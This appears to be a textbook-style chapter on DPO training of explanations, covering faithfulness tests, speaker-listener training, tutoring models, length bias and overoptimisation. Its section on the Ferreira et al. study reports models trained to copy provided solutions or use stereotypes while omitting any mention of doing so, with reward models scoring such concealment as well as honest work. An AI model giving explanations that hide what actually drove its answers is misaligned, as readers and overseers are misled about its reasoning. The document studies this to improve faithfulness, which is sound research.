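A person or a model labels most preference pairs by reading two explanations and picking one. A reader can tell whether an explanation is clear and convincing, and a reward model can learn to predict the reader's choice, but neither has access to what caused the answer being explained.

### What the text leaves out

Suppose two models are given the same prompt, and both answer "steel" and explain, in the same words, that electrons move freely in metals. The first relied on what it had learned about electrons and the second on an association between shiny objects and electricity, so the explanation is faithful only for the first. A judge who sees only the prompt and the text has no grounds for scoring the two explanations differently. Averaging the scores of a thousand physics teachers would smooth out their disagreements but add no information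 about either model.

Careful readers can spot some unfaithful explanations. They will notice, for example, if the reasoning in a chain of thought supports "wood" but the final answer is "steel". Training on readers' choices can therefore remove visible faults, but it can also make explanations less faithful. If readers dislike the true reason for an answer, DPO lowers the probability that the model states that reason, while the reason may still influence the answer.

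### Two forbidden cues

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) introduces two tasks in which this can happen. In Math Book, a model solves multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt contains three problems, the solutions to two of them (including the one the model has to solve), and an instruction not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model fills a gap with a male or female pronoun in a sentence that mentions a profession, such as toolmaker, and is told not to rely on stereotypes.

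The experimenters measured reliance on these cues by replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and asking again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the cue and the model gave the cued answer (the correct option or the stereotypical pronoun) only when the cue was present. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model checked whether each explanation mentioned the cue. On a sample of 100 responses, its labels matched the experimenters' in 95% of cases for Math Book and 79% for BiasQA.

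Reward models can encourage language models not to mention the cue. For 200 Math Book problems, Ferreira and colleagues compared correct responses that mentioned using the solutions with correct responses that didn't. A reward model scored both kinds highly without the instruction. When the instruction was included, it gave lower scores only to the responses that mentioned using the solutions, so a response that copies the solution without saying so scores as well as honest work.

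They used DPO to train Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Math Book had 3,000 training problems and 254 test problems, and BiasQA had 2,541 training sentences and 315 test sentences. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst as a pair. They did this with two public reward models, of 8 and 27 billion parameters. They set β to 0.1 and ran each experiment three times.

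On Math Book, DPO increased the model's reliance on the solution much more than it increased how often the model mentioned it. Before training, the larger Llama model answered 74.8% of problems correctly with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it, and mentioned the solution in only 1.6% of responses. After DPO with the 27-billion-parameter reward model, these figures rose to 81.6%, 57.7% and 4.3%.

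On BiasQA, stereotypical answers rose from 60.3% to 63.4% with the smaller reward model and to 65.9% with the larger one. The share of responses that acknowledged a stereotype fell from 26.3% to 15.1% with the smaller reward model but hardly changed with the larger one.

### Giving the reward model causal information

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model evidence about what caused each answer. They compared the answer in each training response with the answer to the same prompt without the cue. If the two differed, they added a disclaimer to the response before scoring it, such as a statement that the model had used the solutions. A stricter version added the disclaimer only if the model gave the cued answer with the cue and a different one without it.

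The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations from the 8-billion-parameter model, using the larger reward model. "Greedy" means one response generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, and "majority" means the majority answer among 16 samples.

| Training | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
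| DPO, ordinary reward | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO, disclaimer if answers differ | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| DPO, stricter disclaimer | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary DPO made unfaithful explanations more common in every column. With the smaller reward model, they also increased on Math Book but fell somewhat on BiasQA. The largest increase was in the 3-billion-parameter model, where the majority figure for Math Book rose from 21.1% to 39.9% with either reward model.

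The larger Llama model gave fewer unfaithful explanations with the disclaimers than with ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons across both reward models. The disclaimers worked much better on BiasQA than on Math Book, where the majority figure stayed above its starting level even with the stricter version.

On BiasQA, with the larger reward model and greedy responses, the gap in stereotypical answers between sentences with and without the profession was 17.6 points after ordinary DPO and 9.8 with the simpler disclaimer. The smaller gap overstates the improvement, because most of the change came from the neutral sentences, where the rate of stereotypical answers rose from 48.4% to 54.3%. The rate on sentences that named a profession fell only from 65.9% to 64.1%.

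Chance also affects the percentages in the table. A model that picked pronouns at random would choose the stereotypical pronoun with the profession and the other pronoun without the profession a quarter of the time, and the test would count most of its explanations in those cases as unfaithful. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

The disclaimer also penalises reliance on a cue whether or not the explanation mentions it. This removes the advantage of hiding the cue but doesn't reward disclosing it. A trainer who wants disclosure needs a reward more like the one Cheah and colleagues used, which is given for mentioning an influence that changed the answer.

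The same reward models had clearer effects when Ferreira and colleagues used them without DPO, to pick the best of 16 responses from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Selection with the larger reward model raised Math Book accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while mentions of the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The stricter disclaimer reduced accuracy to 87.5%, closing 41% of the gap to the 78.6% that selection achieved with no solution in the prompt. On BiasQA, the same disclaimer closed 71% of the gap. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so its wording alone does not explain the result.

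Selection probably benefits more because the causal check applies directly to the responses it chooses between. After DPO, the model has to apply what it learned to new questions without the check. A preliminary test on 300 programming questions suggests that little of this learning transfers to a new subject. Models trained with disclaimers relied less on the solutions than ordinary DPO models in five of eight comparisons, by at most 2.8 points.

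The method also requires the trainer to know which cue to remove. In the spoon example, someone would have to suspect shine and weight before testing for them.

### A speaker and a listener

Readers' reactions are better suited to judging whether an explanation gets its message across. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a "speaker" that describes an image classifier's prediction to a "listener" who cannot see the image. The speaker starts from random weights rather than a general language model, and it produces lists of claims from a fixed vocabulary, such as "yellow belly: yes". The experiment is therefore mainly informative about how to rank explanations.

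The classifier stays fixed while the speaker and the listener, both neural networks, train in alternation. One round goes as follows:

1. The speaker writes four lists of claims for each image.
2. A score ranks the four lists, which gives six preference pairs.
3. DPO trains the speaker on these pairs, with the previous round's speaker as the reference model and a β of 0.6.
4. The new speaker writes eight lists for each image.
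5. The listener trains on these lists to guess the classifier's prediction.

The score for a list is

(true positive claims + 0.4 × true negative claims) / number of claims + 0.2 × P(prediction | list)

Teneggi and colleagues call the first term fidelity. A positive claim is that the image has a feature, and a negative claim is that it lacks one. The second term is utility, in which P is the probability that the listener assigns to the classifier's actual prediction.

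Suppose the classifier has identified a goldfinch. One list contains six true positive claims that fit many birds, such as "black eye", and the listener gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.05. Its score is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. Another list has five true positive claims and one true negative claim, and the listener's probability is 0.7. Its score is 0.9 + 0.14 = 1.04, so it becomes the preferred list. Without the utility term, the first list would win. (The derivation uses the logarithm of the listener's probability, which gives the same order here.)

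The next table shows how often the listener recovered the classifier's prediction. A literal speaker trains on fidelity alone, and a pragmatic speaker on the full score. V-IP, an existing method, trains the choice of claims together with a predictor.

| Dataset | Possible predictions | Claims per list | Literal | V-IP | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 6 | 13.49% | 26.17% | 52.76% |
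| ImageNet subset (objects) | 300 | 12 | 33.72% | 51.05% | 67.10% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 2 | 4 | 84.62% | not tested | 98.72% |

Utility clearly improved communication with short lists, though V-IP did better with long ones. But utility also made the pragmatic speaker's claims about the X-rays less accurate than the literal speaker's. On birds, it led the pragmatic speaker to describe images of the same species more similarly than the human annotations did, as if the list were partly a code for the species.

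The vocabulary limits what such a code can convey. For X-rays, the classifier predicts lung opacity, and Teneggi and colleagues left that term out of the list of claims. Free text has no such safeguard, so an explanation that contains the word "steel" lets a listener guess the answer "steel", however poor the explanation is. Asking the listener to predict the model's answer to a related question, as Mayne and colleagues did, makes this shortcut much less useful.

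The speaker could also adapt to different audiences. Teneggi and colleagues simulated a doctor who preferred medical terms and a patient who preferred everyday ones. The speaker's lists shifted towards each one's preferred terms without reducing the listener's accuracy. These preferences came from a formula rather than from real doctors or patients.

### Testing the lists on people

In the human study, 40 participants learned to recognise five bird species labelled Bird A to Bird E. Each then identified 20 birds from lists of claims alone. The lists came from V-IP, a random baseline, a literal speaker and two pragmatic speakers, one of which had adapted to a listener who preferred claims about the head, colour and pattern. Teneggi and colleagues report that the pragmatic speakers improved overall accuracy, and that the adapted one improved it most.

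Results varied a lot by species. Participants recognised the American goldfinch 6% of the time from the literal speaker's list, 52% from the unadapted pragmatic speaker's and 79% from the adapted one's. Only the adapted speaker mentioned the black wings and forehead. For Wilson's warbler, the figures were 44%, 60% and 36%, and the adapted speaker's list left out the bill, a detail that seems to have helped people. Each percentage is based on only about 32 responses, so the gap between 44% and 60% could be due to chance.

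The experimenters also chose species that the listener networks recognised well, which favours the pragmatic speakers. The network still recognised every goldfinch from the unadapted speaker's lists, while people recognised about half. Simulated readers are therefore a poor substitute for real ones.

None of this makes the lists faithful to the classifier, because fidelity here compares the claims with the image and so measures correctness in the sense used earlier. A list can correctly mention a bird's yellow belly even if the classifier relied on the shape of the bill. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work could define fidelity by the concepts that significantly affect the classifier's predictions.

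### What readers preferred, and whether they did better

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained models to write free-text replies to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. For each of 29,390 pairs, GPT-5 wrote the preferred reply and GPT-4.1 made a worse version by damaging one quality, such as factual accuracy or the tutor's restraint in giving away the answer. The labels came from this procedure rather than from readers, and inspection showed that the replies meant to be less clear were often just paraphrases. Petukhova and colleagues gave those pairs half weight.

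Ten students and professors of language processing then compared replies in 35 dialogues, with ties allowed. They preferred the SFT version of Qwen3-8B to the original model in 67.6% of comparisons. They preferred the DPO version to the SFT version in 35.3%, which is weak support for the DPO stage even if many of the rest were ties. They preferred the DPO version to GPT-5 in 54.3%, or about 19 of 35 dialogues. When GPT-5 lost, it was usually because it had revealed the final answer.

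Pairs aimed at a fault that a judge can find by checking the reply against the problem, such as a wrong number, worked well. The DPO model often copied a wrong number from the problem or the pupil's work, so Petukhova and colleagues added 20,000 pairs made by altering the numbers in good replies. The share of replies that GPT-5 judged factually correct rose from 60.1% to 70.1%.

Model judges were less reliable on teaching quality. GPT-5 rated 76% of its own factually correct replies as giving the pupil a clear next step, while a smaller specialised evaluator rated 20% of them that way.

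*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) reported a more favourable result for DPO. Annotators ranked a DPO model's replies above those of human tutors and GPT-4o, both on teaching principles and on how likely the pupil was to answer correctly next. The paper interprets the second result as evidence that the model sets manageable tasks, but an easier question would also raise the chance of a correct answer, whether or not the pupil learned more from it. Petukhova and colleagues say that their own evaluation didn't measure learning.

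Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, measured performance. Participants decided whether a short text was by a person or an AI model, using hints about what to look for. One condition used a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6, trained with DPO on Qwen 3.6's judgements of pairs of hints written by other models. Another used the same model trained with GRPO, where the reward came from a simulator of human decisions that had been trained on 21,263 decisions by real people.

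In the test, 693 people, randomly assigned to four conditions, made 7,455 decisions. With hints from the DPO model, which was trained on a judge's preferences, their estimated accuracy was 51.0% (95% interval 47.5% to 54.5%), close to guessing. With hints from the model trained on human decisions, it was 63.7% (60.4% to 66.8%).

The judge's choices may be part of the reason. Even when an AI model had written the text, the judge picked hints that implied a human author more than 83% of the time. A hint can imply a human author by pointing out informal words like "pumped", or an AI model by pointing out a neatly balanced phrase.

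The two conditions differ in algorithm and data as well as in labels, so the gap of nearly 13 points can't be attributed to preference labels alone. A fairer comparison is with a third condition, which used the same GRPO method but replaced real human decisions with Qwen's imitations of them. Its accuracy was 55.1%, so using data from real people raised accuracy by more than 8 points. Qwen imitated the readers poorly. It identified 76.4% of texts correctly when playing the part of a participant, compared with 51.3% for people in the original data.

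These hints are advice to people about a text, not reports of why a model reached a verdict. A hint can also raise accuracy by steering people towards the right answer, without making them better at spotting AI text on their own.

Shu and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and others in which people's trust and preferences did not predict how well they performed with different explanations. In a later experiment, the design that helped people most got the least favourable ratings.

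Preference labels are still the right evidence for whether an explanation suits its reader. Only patients can say whether an explanation of a diagnosis uses words they know and goes into the detail they want. But researchers have to test patients' decisions to find out whether the explanation improves them, and test the model to find out whether the explanation is faithful.

### What a combined score can repair

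A trainer who wants both qualities can add a usefulness score to a faithfulness score and rank explanations by the total. Suppose the model chose "steel" because of shine and weight, and the scores are as follows:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Usefulness to readers |
|---|---|---|
| A: Electrons move freely in metals. | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B: Steel is shiny and heavy. | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C: Spoons are usually steel. | 0.1 | 0.1 |

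If the total is faithfulness plus α times usefulness, B beats A when α is below 1.2 and loses when it is above. The right α depends on whether the explanation is for a pupil or for an engineer looking for faults, so no experiment can determine it.

A safer rule keeps only the pairs in which one explanation wins on both scores. It would train the model to prefer A to C and B to C, and would drop the pair of A and B. The trainer could also discard every explanation below a minimum faithfulness score and let readers rank the rest, since readers are good at choosing the clearest of several faithful explanations. In the spoon example, a minimum of 0.5 leaves only B, so the trainer would have to sample more explanations to make a pair.

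The choice of evidence matters most when scores are combined. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) trains explanations of recommendations with DPO on pairs that model judges have scored for correctness, informativeness and linguistic quality. It then uses evaluators calibrated to human judgements to choose the final model. Combining several text-based scores can correct for a judge that gives too much weight to style or length, but it cannot show whether the recommender relied on the stated reason unless one of the scores draws on the recommender's behaviour. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains the scores of a reward model, gets closer to testing faithfulness because it builds its DPO pairs by changing the inputs and checking which proposed reasons fit the resulting scores.

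Agreement among several models cannot replace such a test, because an explanation that persuades both people and models may still misdescribe the model that wrote it. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), users gave higher ratings to chains of thought that consistently led other models to the same answer, although the comparison covered only four combinations of models.

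Adding a faithfulness score helps only as far as that score is accurate. If readers' scores are consistent and the faithfulness scores are mostly noise, the combined ranking will mainly reflect what readers like.

Ranking also cannot add a reason that is missing from the candidates. If all five sampled explanations cite free electrons but the model relied on shine, the best of them is still unfaithful. The trainer then needs another source of explanations, such as the targets that Doi and colleagues built by finding the word with the most influence on the answer.

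## Why trained models write at greater length

Models often write longer responses after DPO, and the increase can be much larger than the length differences in the preference data. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tulu 2 models, noted this increase early on. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of it.

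In one study, researchers trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the models' responses were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. Of the three β values the researchers tried (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05), smaller ones gave longer responses.

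These results, like most evidence on length, come from dialogue, summaries and general instructions, but the three causes below could affect any pair of texts, including explanations.

### Longer responses in the data

A gap of 3.9 tokens is tiny compared with the standard deviation of dialogue response lengths, which is about 74 tokens. But DPO can amplify a small, consistent difference. In one case, an average of one extra bold heading per preferred response led a model to write 81 bold headings.

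The bias often comes from whoever labels the pairs, and it doesn't always favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, using a language model to lengthen solutions to two to three times the original or more. The oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, scored the correct solution higher 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Allen AI, scored the correct solution higher 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. Ranking explanations with a reward model may therefore teach the policy to ramble or to leave things out.

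### Sums over tokens

The log-ratio of an explanation is a sum over its tokens, so the same average change per token has a larger effect on the total in a longer explanation. Suppose one explanation has 80 tokens and another has 120, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1 without teaching the policy which explanation is better. Their log-ratios are 8 and 12. If the longer explanation is preferred, the margin is 4 and, at a β of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. If the shorter one is preferred, the margin is −4 and the loss rises to 0.913.

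If the longer explanation is preferred in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half, the two halves' effects on length cancel at the start of training. If the longer explanation usually wins, training can lower the loss by making long texts more likely in general. Summing log-probabilities over tokens therefore amplifies a length bias in the data but doesn't create one.

In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO itself is biased towards length. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the derivative for the preferred response is π(y_l | x)/π(y_w | x) times the size of the derivative for the rejected one. They conclude that DPO pushes hardest to make long preferred responses more likely, because long responses have low probabilities.

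This argument doesn't work as it stands, because training adjusts the network's parameters rather than the probabilities directly. The derivative of a probability with respect to a parameter is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the extra factor of the probability cancels the ratio. Both log-probabilities have the same coefficient in the DPO gradient, β times the pair's weight. Length still matters only because a longer response adds more token terms to the gradient.

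### Lengths beyond the data

A bias towards the longer of two responses doesn't by itself explain why a trained model writes responses far longer than both. The way responses end may be part of the reason. After each token, the model either continues or writes a special token that ends the response. A small drop in the chance of ending at each token can make responses much longer. If the chance is 2%, responses average 50 tokens, and if it falls to 1%, they average 100. The loss does little to correct this because pairs of 75-token responses contain little evidence about when a 200-token response should have stopped.

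Park and colleagues looked for this kind of extrapolation in the implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own responses. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside the training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits errors in a reward model.

The response lengths are stronger evidence of extrapolation than this correlation. When a model scores its own samples, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The summed log-ratio therefore tends to grow with length for any policy that differs from the reference model, even if the policy has learned no preference for long responses.

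### A penalty for length

Park and colleagues add a charge for length to the RLHF objective. With |y| as the number of tokens in a response and α as the price of each token, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − α|y| − β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

The derivation then follows the same steps as for ordinary DPO. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − α|y|)/β] / Z(x)

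Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x)

Z cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, which leaves

Loss = −average of log σ(β · margin + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

The penalty has a plus sign because it attributes part of the preference for a longer response to its length, which leaves less of the preference for the policy to learn. If the preferred explanation has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 80, an α of 0.01 adds 0.4 inside σ, and the pair's starting weight falls from 0.5 to 0.401. If the lengths are reversed, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.599.

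Park and colleagues compare the extra term to a separate learning rate for each pair, but it also changes where the loss is lowest. If 73% of readers prefer the 120-token explanation to the 80-token one, the loss is lowest when β · margin is 0.6 instead of 1. If 73% prefer the 80-token one, the loss is lowest at 1.4.

The strength of the penalty depends on β as well as α. In the best policy, each additional token multiplies a response's probability by exp(−α/β), compared with the policy without the penalty. When α is 0.01, this factor is 0.905 at a β of 0.1 and 0.819 at a β of 0.05, so an α that works at one β may be far too strong at a smaller one.

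### What the penalty achieved

The regularised models' responses were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared their responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. At the same β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The gains are larger when models are compared at the same length instead of the same β. Regularised models trained with a small β wrote responses about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with a β of 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The paper gives the small values as 0.05 and 0.01, but its experiments used only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, so "0.01" is probably a misprint for 0.1. It also gives α for the summaries as 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and as 0.02 and 0.05 in another. The smaller pair is more plausible,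 since at an α of 0.5 a difference of 20 tokens would add 10 inside σ and far outweigh the other terms.

The regularised models in this comparison also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model. The result therefore shows that a length penalty makes a small β usable, but not that the penalty improves quality at a given β.

In one dialogue run with ordinary DPO, responses became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length penalty, the win rate rose throughout two passes and ended higher. However, length control doesn't remove overoptimisation in general.

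Responses lengthened much less in a smaller experiment with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. They averaged 252 tokens after SFT, 276 after DPO and 269 after DPO with the penalty.

One sample conversation suggests that a length penalty can reduce rambling without preventing made-up details. Someone asks whether anyone can drive a rental van. The SFT model answers "No." The DPO model digresses into petrol stations, a driver's manual on Amazon and the environmental benefits of renting. The length-regularised model answers briefly and directly that drivers need a licence and 2.5 years of experience. GPT-4 counted this as a win, but the 2.5-year figure looks invented.

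### Averaging, sampling and discounting tokens

Other remedies change how the tokens add up. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens:

Loss = −average of log σ(β · log-ratio of y_w / |y_w| − β · log-ratio of y_l / |y_l|)

In the example with 80 and 120 tokens, both averages are 0.1, so the general rise in log-probability no longer affects the loss. But each token of the shorter explanation now counts 1.5 times as much as each token of the longer one.

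Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drop the reference model and require a minimum difference γ:

Loss = −average of log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)

Averaging is essential without the reference model. A long response starts with a much lower total log-probability than a short one, so a loss based on totals would have to inflate the long response's probability to rank it first. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model wrote longer and worse text. Adding averaging to ordinary DPO clearly helped only in one set-up, where the data had a strong length bias. This fits the view that summing log-probabilities amplifies a bias already in the data.

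*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, describes SimPO's averaging as a direct answer to length bias. Averaging does address the bias that comes from summing log-probabilities over tokens, but if readers prefer long explanations, a policy can still learn that from their labels. Meng and colleagues describe SimPO's exploitation of length as minimal, yet it made Gemma-2-9B's responses 17% longer, while making Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 4% shorter.

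*Tulu 3* (2024) compared ordinary DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only length-normalised DPO outperformed the starting checkpoint overall. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) followed the same recipe with a β of 5, which is normal when the loss averages log-ratios over tokens.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduced SamPO, which keeps the sums but randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both sums have the same number of terms. In the example, each log-ratio would be about 8 and the margin about zero.

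LD-DPO, the method that Liu, Bai and colleagues propose, discounts the extra tokens instead. If the shorter response has m tokens, the log-probability of the longer one becomes

(sum over its first m tokens) + α · (sum over the remaining tokens)

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the effect of everything after token m. At 0.5, the longer explanation's log-ratio in the example is 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, so the general rise produces a margin of 2 instead of 4.

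Liu, Bai and colleagues compared these methods on six models trained with UltraFeedback. The table gives their results for two versions of Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2. Base is a model they fine-tuned themselves, and Instruct is Meta's finished chat model. The win rates are measured against GPT-4 and corrected for length.

| Method | Base, tokens | Base, win rate | Instruct, tokens | Instruct, win rate |
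|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 167 | 8.40% | 326 | 38.28% |
| DPO | 235 | 12.58% | 393 | 40.21% |
| DPO with length penalty | 155 | 12.15% | 318 | 41.07% |
| SimPO | 194 | 9.96% | 374 | 39.14% |
| SamPO | 200 | 14.62% | 368 | 40.77% |
| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.82% | 308 | 44.00% |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models, with responses 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's. However, the researchers tried ten values of α for LD-DPO and picked the best for each model, while the length penalty and SimPO each had one fixed setting. Some of LD-DPO's lead may come from this extra tuning.

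The best α was always above zero, at 0.3 to 0.6 for the three chat models and 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the others. Liu, Bai and colleagues infer that the extra tokens carry some information about quality. But if the longer explanation ends with the clause that names the real reason for the answer, LD-DPO discounts that clause.

### Matching lengths in the pairs

A trainer can also remove the bias before training. The strictest way is to keep only pairs whose explanations have nearly the same length. A looser way is to balance the dataset so that, for example, each pair whose preferred explanation is 20 tokens longer is matched by a pair whose preferred explanation is 20 tokens shorter. Balancing keeps more data and still includes pairs in which the shorter explanation is preferred.

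Both methods can discard useful pairs. If readers prefer a 60-token explanation because it includes a step that a 40-token one leaves out, strict matching drops the pair, and the policy can't learn from it that the step matters. Sampling more explanations of the same answer can help, because the trainer may find a 60-token explanation that lacks the step. Matching also doesn't teach the policy when to stop, so outputs can still grow longer for other reasons.

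The source of the preference pairs also seems to affect length. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on pairs of its own responses (on-policy data), and its outputs became 3% shorter. Liu, Bai and colleagues trained the same model on UltraFeedback, and its outputs became 21% longer. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the labeller, so on-policy data may not be the only reason for the difference in length.

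### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested ways to reduce response length in iterative DPO. Neither a length penalty in the reward nor the loss from Park and colleagues had much effect. The paper's own method, which tries to preserve the mix of preferences in the original human data, shortened responses more.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let training estimate the length bias instead of fixing a price per token. They call a response long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. In the simplest version, their loss is

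−average of log σ(β · margin + θ · d)

where d is 1 if the preferred response is the long one, −1 if the rejected one is, and 0 if neither is. Training adjusts θ together with the policy. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, θ settled at about 0.7. At that value, a pair with a margin of zero has a weight of 0.33 if its preferred response is the long one.

The training data came from MultiPref, in which four of 227 annotators judged each pair. The gap in the table measures the remaining bias. It is the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting labels on new pairs with one long response, minus its accuracy on new pairs whose responses are similar in length.

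| Method | 0.5B model, tokens | 0.5B model, gap | 8B model, tokens | 8B model, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| DPO with length penalty | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length, and the penalty removed 77% to 89%. SamPO's responses were longer than DPO's, contrary to the results from Liu, Bai and colleagues, so SamPO's effect on length seems to depend on the set-up.

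Ferrara and colleagues interpret the penalty's negative gap as a new bias towards short responses. But annotators chose the long response about 73% of the time. A policy that ignored length would fail to predict the choices they made because of length, so it could have a negative gap without preferring short responses. A gap of zero is therefore not clearly the right target.

They used an α of 0.005 for the length penalty. At the published value of 0.02, the smaller model's responses collapsed to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting, adjusted for length, rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. Penalising length had apparently increased the use of Markdown.

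Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone can't determine how much length is too much. If every annotator favours long responses equally, the votes are the same whether length makes responses better or everyone overvalues it, so someone has to decide how much of the preference to keep.

### Length-controlled evaluation

Judges can share the training labels' bias toward longer answers, which makes a wordier model look better than it is. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the reward model that Ferrara and colleagues used as a judge ranked the methods almost exactly by the length of their responses.

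AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this by fitting a regression to the judge's choices that includes the difference in length as an input. It then estimates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. The correction can change which method wins. Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral chat model with DPO and with CPO, which uses total log-probabilities without a reference model. CPO had the higher raw win rate (28.8% against 24.9%), but DPO had the higher win rate after the correction (26.8% against 23.8%).

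Correcting for length changes only how the model is measured, and it may remove part of the credit for a longer explanation even when the added length comes from a step that readers need. A word limit avoids this problem. If both models have to explain each answer in at most 60 words, readers can judge which uses the space better.

### When a longer explanation is worse

"Electrons move freely in metals" may be enough for an electrician. A pupil might also need "Steel is a metal, so a current can pass through it" and "Wood holds its electrons tightly". These sentences make the explanation about four times as long, but they complete the argument. Adding "In metals, electrons are free to move" and "This freedom of movement is important" instead would lengthen it by a similar amount but give the pupil nothing new.

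Faithfulness complicates the judgement. If the model chose "steel" because of shine and weight, the sentences about electrons help the pupil but lead an engineer away from the real reason. A longer explanation can also look more faithful by listing many possible reasons. One that cites electrons, shine, weight and the frequency of steel spoons will probably mention whatever influenced the answer, but the reader can't tell which reason mattered. A test that only checks whether an explanation mentions an influence would reward such a list, so the reward from Cheah and colleagues also requires the explanation to omit insertions that had no effect.

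Training on explanations doesn't always make them longer. In Sun and colleagues' tests on logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's chains of thought averaged 284 tokens before training. Training on each of four faithfulness scores gave averages between 271 and 289 tokens, while training on a fifth, the Filler Token score, raised the average to 324. These figures cover one model and one dataset, but they make sense because the model generated all the pairs and none of the labels came from readers who might like detail.

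### Checks on the data and the outputs

Before training, the trainer can count, for each subject, how often the preferred explanation is longer and by how many tokens. It also helps to test the judge on padded copies of explanations. If the judge scores an explanation higher after someone adds a sentence that repeats an earlier one, a model trained on the judge's labels will learn to repeat itself.

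The trainer should sample explanations for new questions at several checkpoints, starting early, because length can start to drift within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The full distribution of lengths is more useful than the average, which a few very long explanations can distort. The trainer should set a high generation limit and record how many explanations reach it. If training uses a length penalty, the trainer should also monitor formatting.

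To distinguish useful steps from padding, the trainer can delete one sentence at a time and test the shortened explanation on readers. If the explanation is meant to teach, the trainer checks whether pupils can still answer a related question about conduction. If it is meant to be faithful, the trainer checks whether an observer can still predict the model's answer about graphite. A sentence is probably padding if deleting it changes neither result.

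## When further optimisation lowers quality

DPO can make a model's responses worse while its loss is still falling. Overoptimisation occurs when independent judges rate the policy's responses lower even as it fits the preference pairs better or moves further from the reference model. In RLHF, the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. DPO has no separate reward model, so researchers instead plot independently judged quality against the KL divergence from the reference model.

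### The original measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this measurement for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on the labels and optimised a policy against each one. As optimisation continued, the gold model's score for the policy's responses rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

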